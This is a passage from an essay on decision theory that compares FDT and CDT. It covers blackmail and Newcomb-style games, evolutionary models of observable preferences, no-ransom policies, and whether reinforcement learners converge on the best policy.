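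None of the games involves blackmail. The nearest is the transparent-box game, or equivalently Parfit's hitchhiker, where an agent following the better rule gives up little when the time comes. If a driver can detect lies only 70% of the time, people who would pay her $1,000 still lose less on average ($300,700) than people who wouldn't ($700,000). But against a blackmailer of the same accuracy, with the usual losses of 1 for paying and 9 for refusing, payers lose 0.7 on average and refusers lose 2.7. An FDT agent who knew this would pay, as a CDT agent would, so a contest between them would be a tie.

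### When others can observe preferences

Economists have studied a similar question for longer, using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. People in these models do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many descendants they leave. For example, someone might hate unfairness enough to turn down money, and the models show whether that trait spreads.

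A willingness to refuse low offers can spread if others know about it. Suppose one person proposes how to divide $10 with another, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, so the proposer offers him $1. If the proposer knows that a responder would refuse anything below $4, she offers him $4. He does better because he is willing to refuse, without ever having to. But if the proposer can't tell which responders would refuse $1, and few would, she offers everyone $1. Those who refuse it get nothing.

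Models with random matching usually give the same result as this example. Evolution tends to favour something other than pure self-interest when people know each other's preferences, but it leads to self-interest when preferences are private, as Ok and Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in 2007. Friedman and Singh's vengeful types likewise need others to recognise them at least some of the time.

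Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, applied the approach to decision rules. Their model pairs predictors with people at random, and each predictor observes the person's type to predict that person's choice. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and takes one box. The other ignores its predictability and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxers, and Albert and Heiner use an explicit causal analysis to prove that this result doesn't depend on unusual assumptions about causation. A causal decision theorist has no reason to object to it, because a person's type exists before the prediction and influences it.

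The effect of poor observation depends on whether signals are rare or uninformative. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can upset an otherwise stable outcome if it fully reveals the other person's preferences. Their result concerns strict Nash equilibria, outcomes where each player would lose by changing only their own choice. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this doesn't happen when the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it.

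Topper's payoffs can illustrate the difference. Suppose 99% of a population always defects and 1% cooperates only with people they recognize as their own kind. When two of these conditional cooperators meet, each learns for certain what the other is like one time in a hundred, and they then get 7 instead of 4. The rest of the time they defect, so they lose nothing. If they instead always receive a signal that is right only 51% of the time, about 99% of the people who appear to be conditional cooperators are ordinary defectors, because conditional cooperators are so rare. Anyone who cooperates based on this signal nearly always loses by it.

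This suggests that an engineer can gain more by letting a few blackmailers verify a machine's disposition than by giving all of them a faint impression of it. Suppose 1% of blackmailers can verify the machine's code and the rest threaten everyone. On average, a machine that refuses all demands loses 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, while one that refuses only the blackmailers who have verified its code loses 0.99, slightly less than the 1 lost by a machine that always pays. This works only if the machine can tell which blackmailers have verified its code.

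### Refusal policies for ransoms

Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for kidnapped citizens, and a ban on paying ransomware gangs would impose a similar policy on companies. These are the closest real counterparts to a known refuser, because the policy is public and there are enough victims to count. Showing that refusal deters extortion would not be enough to establish that it is the better rule.

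If kidnappers take 20 out of every 100,000 travellers from a country that pays ransoms, and 10 out of every 100,000 from an otherwise similar country that refuses, then refusing halves the threat rate. Refusing has the better lifetime score only if a kidnapping is less than twice as bad when the ransom is refused as when it is paid. If it is nine times as bad, the refusing country's rate would need to be below about 2.2 per 100,000, almost 90% lower than the paying country's.

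Estimating even the ratio of the two rates is difficult. The countries' citizens may travel to different places, and kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality when they seize him. Some kidnappers want publicity or the release of prisoners, and refusing to pay doesn't remove those motives. A government that refuses in public may pay in secret, or let families and employers pay, so kidnappers may still collect ransoms for citizens of a country classed as a refuser. A country might also adopt a no-ransom policy because kidnappers were already targeting its citizens, which would make refusing look less effective than it is.

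Comparing countries can also exaggerate the effect of refusing to pay. If kidnappers respond to one country's refusal by taking more citizens of the countries that pay, the gap between their kidnapping rates widens but the total number of kidnappings stays the same. This shift is a gain for an engineer who cares only about her own machine, but not for someone choosing a policy for every country.

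Ransomware attackers who send the same program to thousands of companies don't select targets by their willingness to pay, so being known to refuse does little to protect a single company. A national ban on ransom payments could still reduce attacks by making the whole country less profitable to target, if attackers can direct their efforts elsewhere. Researchers would have to count attacks to measure this, since a fall in reported payments might only mean that companies hide them once they are illegal. Even a clear reduction in attacks wouldn't favour FDT over CDT, because a ban is a form of binding. It prevents victims from paying or penalises them for it, and a CDT agent responds to both.

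### Learning the best policy by trial and error

An engineer without such data might let her machine learn from experience whether to refuse. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that a common type of learning program can't be relied on to find the best policy when its environment responds to the policy it follows.

Their opening example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers randomly choose each day whether the car drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which was chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving may do better because it prevents accidents. If the company then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer. The experiment missed this effect because it compared individual acts while the policy's reputation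 stayed fixed.

These programs are value-based learners. For each situation, they keep an estimate of how much reward each act will bring, including later rewards, and update it after every attempt. They increasingly pick the act with the highest estimate, but occasionally explore by trying others.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act an agent takes under it is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Their main theorem concerns learners whose estimates of each act's value become accurate if their policy converges, and who come to choose almost only the acts with the highest estimates. If such a learner's policy converges, it must be strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps meeting.

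In Newcomb's problem this rules out the best policy. Their version has prizes of 10 and 5, and the chance that the opaque box is full equals the probability *p* that the policy takes one box. Taking one box is then worth 10*p*, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. The learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more whatever its current policy, so it shifts towards two-boxing. But the average reward of the whole policy is

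*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The learner can settle only on two-boxing, and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always takes its highest-rated act can't follow that policy, so its choices never settle. Bell and colleagues also ran a program that chooses more randomly at first and gradually favours the better act. In a variant where the best policy chooses one city two thirds of the time, this program reliably found that policy as long as the randomness faded slowly enough. So trial and error can succeed when the best policy happens to be ratifiable.

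Paying blackmail is ratifiable, but refusing generally isn't. Suppose a machine starts out refusing a blackmailer who correctly predicts its response 95% of the time. It still receives a few demands, and when it tries paying, it loses 1 instead of 9, so it learns to pay. Its average loss then rises from 0.45 to 0.95, but it can't detect the mistake from its estimates, because it still loses only 1 each time it pays.

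If the blackmailer never made mistakes, the machine might keep its policy of refusing, because it would receive no demands and so could not learn that paying one is better than refusing it. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only situations that the learner meets again and again.

A program can avoid the problem by learning the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues note that such learners usually converge on the best policy among those they consider, but say it is not yet clear how practical the approach is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, rather than only learning the value of each act.

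Comparing policies by experience takes many encounters when one possible loss is much larger than the other. With losses of 1 and 9 and a blackmailer who is right 95% of the time, refusing reduces the average loss by 0.5. The machine would have to try each policy on about 60 potential blackmailers for that difference to be twice its standard error. In the version of Mechanical Blackmail where the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers 0.09% of the time, refusing saves $100 on average only because a loss of $1,000,000 is so rare. The machine would need about 360,000 encounters as a refuser to detect that saving.
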